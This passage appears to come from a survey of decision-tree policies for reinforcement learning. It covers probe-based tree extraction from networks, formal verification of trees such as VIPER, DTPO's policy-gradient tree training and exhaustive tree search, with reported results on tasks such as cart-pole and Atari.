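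It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that for every path starting at the root of the hidden tree, including paths that stop before a leaf, some weighted sum of the network's activations equals 1 for inputs that follow the path and 0 for all others. Suppose the tree first tests whether an applicant has missed a payment and then whether she has a guarantor. One weighted sum must equal 1 only for applicants who have missed a payment, and another must equal 1 only for those who have missed a payment and have no guarantor.

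If the assumption holds, the algorithm can find the tree as follows:

1. For each single condition, fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations that tries to predict whether the condition holds. Keep the conditions for which this works.
2. Add one more condition to each of these, probe the combinations, and again keep those that work. Repeat until the combinations are as long as the tree is deep.
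3. Assemble the surviving combinations into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

The search stays manageable because a network can encode only a limited number of combinations this way without very large activations or weights. Boix-Adserà proved that when the inputs are uniformly random, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the tree and some other quantities. For other input distributions, the time can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

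To test the assumption, Boix-Adserà trained networks on random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs, five trees for each depth from 2 to 5. At depth 4, all five trees the algorithm recovered were right on every test input. It needed about 94,000 probes, or 0.15% of the possible combinations. At depth 5, with about 540,000 probes, four trees were fully accurate and the other was right 97% of the time. When the algorithm kept only the ten best combinations at each step, accuracy at depth 5 fell to between 69% and 81%.

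These networks had all learned a small tree, but a network trained to drive a car or recognise photographs may not contain one. Boix-Adserà left tests beyond artificial tasks to future work. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations. Showing that the network uses it would take an experiment like the one in which Hada and colleagues edited a network's internal features.

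Boix-Adserà also proved that copying a network takes little data if a tree of the permitted kind can match it exactly. The number of inputs needed is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of failure, and doesn't depend on how complex the models are. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 300 times a constant. But the proof doesn't provide a fast way to find the tree. If no such tree exists, finding the best approximation can take far more data.

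### What a proof about a tree covers

People can also use a tree to prove that a policy is safe, even if the tree isn't readable. In their 2018 work on VIPER, Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree for a toy version of Pong never loses and that their cart-pole tree is stable, meaning it brings the pole back towards upright from nearby states. They also proved that their tree for Atari Pong is robust, meaning that small enough changes to its inputs don't change its action.

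Trees are convenient to verify, for example when checking robustness. The three-node cart-pole controller described at the start has four leaves, and each covers a simple block of states. In the example given there, the pole swings left at 0.8 radians per second and the controller pushes left. The nearest block where it pushes right begins at a leftward swing of 0.5, so the action can't change as long as each input changes by less than 0.3. A similar proof for a network may have to consider a huge number of on-off patterns of its units.

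VIPER's proofs are about the trees. If a tree never loses at Pong and agrees with its network in 99% of states, the network could still lose because of what it does in the other 1%. The proof covers the deployed system if the tree itself is deployed, or if someone has shown that the tree and the network are equivalent. Otherwise, verifying the tree can only help developers decide where to test the network. For example, if the verifier finds a state from which the tree fails, a developer can run the network from the same state.

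Chang and colleagues' proofs about the tree also apply to the network, because they showed that the two always choose the same action. They tried to prove that a mountain car starting anywhere between −0.11 and −0.10 on the track would reach the top in time. One method gives a solver the whole episode at once, with a copy of the controller for every step. Within 60,000 seconds, this method could handle at most 38 steps with the smallest network and 64 with the equivalent tree. For cart-pole, it couldn't get beyond 10 steps with any controller.

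The alternative is to calculate a box that contains every state the system could reach after a step or two, then repeat the calculation from that box. The boxes include some states that can't occur, so this method may fail to prove something true, but it is much faster. With this method, verification was up to 21 times faster for trees than for networks on mountain car, over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast on cart-pole, over 25 steps (half a second in the standard simulator). Verification is easier with the tree, but these proofs cover only short runs of small systems.

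Deploying the tree instead of the network removes the need for the two to be equivalent, but it can lower performance. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) copied neural policies into trees that can also test the difference between two features. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two simulated walking robots. Kohler and colleagues also consider VIPER's trees too large to be interpretable, so a policy that is easy to verify can still be hard to read.

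### Training on reward

A tree that will replace the network may not need a teacher. It can learn directly from reward, as in ICCTs and SYMPOL.

Silva and colleagues used a very small problem to compare two ways of training a tree without a teacher. Q-learning trains the tree to estimate the value of each action, while policy gradient methods directly raise the probability of actions that turn out well. The problem has four states in a row. The agent moves left or right, earns 1 point in either of the middle states, and stops if it reaches an end. The best policy is to move right in states 1 and 2 and left in states 3 and 4, which keeps the agent moving between the two middle states.

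The tree has a single soft node that compares the state's number with a threshold, ideally 2.5. Silva and colleagues fixed the leaves at suitable values and calculated how policy gradient and Q-learning would each adjust the threshold. With policy gradient, the adjustment was zero at only one point, about 2.465 when the agent started in state 2 and 2.535 when it started in state 3. With Q-learning, it was zero at five points, only one of which was the ideal threshold. Q-learning could therefore settle on a bad threshold even if the rest of the tree was right.

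They concluded that policy gradient is the better choice for soft trees. The example supports this, but it has only one feature and one node, and in real training the leaves would change too. Perhaps only two or three of the five points would hold the threshold in place, since such points usually alternate between attracting and repelling it. Vos and Verwer give a more general reason to prefer policy gradient. Q-learning uses some of a small tree's limited capacity on states that the final policy never visits.

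Silva and colleagues also claimed that training on reward gave up to seven times the return of an ordinary tree fitted to recorded actions. This figure comes from cart-pole, where the fitted tree scored 66.3, the weak baseline mentioned earlier, so it is little evidence against imitation. The threefold improvement they report for lunar lander means very little because it is a ratio of two negative returns, −88 and −281.

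### DTPO and VIPER

Vos and Verwer's method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), trains ordinary trees with policy gradients without ever softening them. It calculates how the tree's outputs should change and then fits a new tree to the changed outputs:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out.
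3. For each recorded state, raise the probability of the action taken if it did better than expected, and lower it if it did worse.
4. Fit a new regression tree to these adjusted probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 1,500 times. Every ten rounds, test a version that always takes its most probable action, and return the best one found.

Suppose a cart-pole tree gives both pushes a probability of 0.5 in every state, and pushing right works well only when the pole is swinging right. The adjusted probability of "push right" might be 0.6 in those states and 0.4 in the others. The next tree can fit these numbers by splitting on the direction of the swing.

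Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER, which copied a DQN, in 17 environments, limiting each tree to 16 leaves. The table shows average returns over three training runs in six of the environments for DTPO, VIPER, the DQN and PPO, a policy gradient method for neural networks.

| Environment | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
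| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

VIPER had the higher average in ten environments and DTPO in seven, although some of the differences were too small to mean much. Most of the large differences came from the teacher. In 3D navigation, the DQN never reached the goal, so VIPER had no useful policy to copy. On the frozen lake, where the agent slips at random and has to avoid holes, Q-learning worked but policy gradients mostly failed.

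In tic-tac-toe, the DQN played almost perfectly, but the tree that copied it still did worse than DTPO's tree. The network's strategy may not fit into 16 leaves, whereas a tree trained on reward can learn a different strategy that does.

For cart-pole, four leaves were enough to get nearly the best possible return. A harder version, in which the pole starts hanging down, needed 64 leaves according to the paper's text and 128 according to a caption. DTPO needs a lot of experience, about 15 million steps in these tests, because each new tree has to relearn everything from the latest batch. This is practical in a fast simulator but rules out training on a real machine. Like other gradient methods, DTPO can also get stuck with a policy that no small change would improve.

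### Searching for the best tree

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) avoids this last problem by replacing training with an exhaustive search over every tree up to a chosen size, with thresholds from a fixed grid. The search returns the tree that reaches the goal soonest or keeps the pole up longest. It needs neither a teacher nor a model of the environment's dynamics, only the ability to run policies and observe the results.

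The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of inner nodes. With four features, ten thresholds for each and two actions, there are 40³ × 2⁴, or about a million, ways to fill in a tree of a given shape with three inner nodes. With seven inner nodes, there are about 42 trillion.

The program rules out many trees without running them. Suppose it has run a tree that checks whether a feature is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed the check was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 wouldn't have changed any decisions, so the program skips to 3. For cart-pole trees of depth 2, this reduced the number of trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 seconds to 0.2. Trees of depth 3 took an average of about five to seven minutes with 20 thresholds per feature, depending on the task.

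The search returns the best tree of the permitted size for the given thresholds and starting states. It can also prove that no tree within these limits solves the task, which neither imitation nor gradient training can do. But the guarantee doesn't extend to other starting states, and the method requires an environment without randomness. Demirović and colleagues acknowledge that it may not handle large trees or tasks with many features.

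### What a tree without a teacher can explain

Training a tree on reward, or finding one by search, follows Rudin's advice. Like any tree that replaces a network, the resulting tree is an exact explanation of its own outputs.

A tree trained on reward can't explain any other policy. DTPO's tic-tac-toe tree plays fairly well, but it doesn't show why the DQN made a particular move, because it wasn't trained to imitate the DQN. Someone investigating a network that has already refused loans or overloaded a power line needs evidence about that network. Such a tree is useful to them mainly as a comparison, because it shows how much performance would be lost by replacing the network with a readable model.
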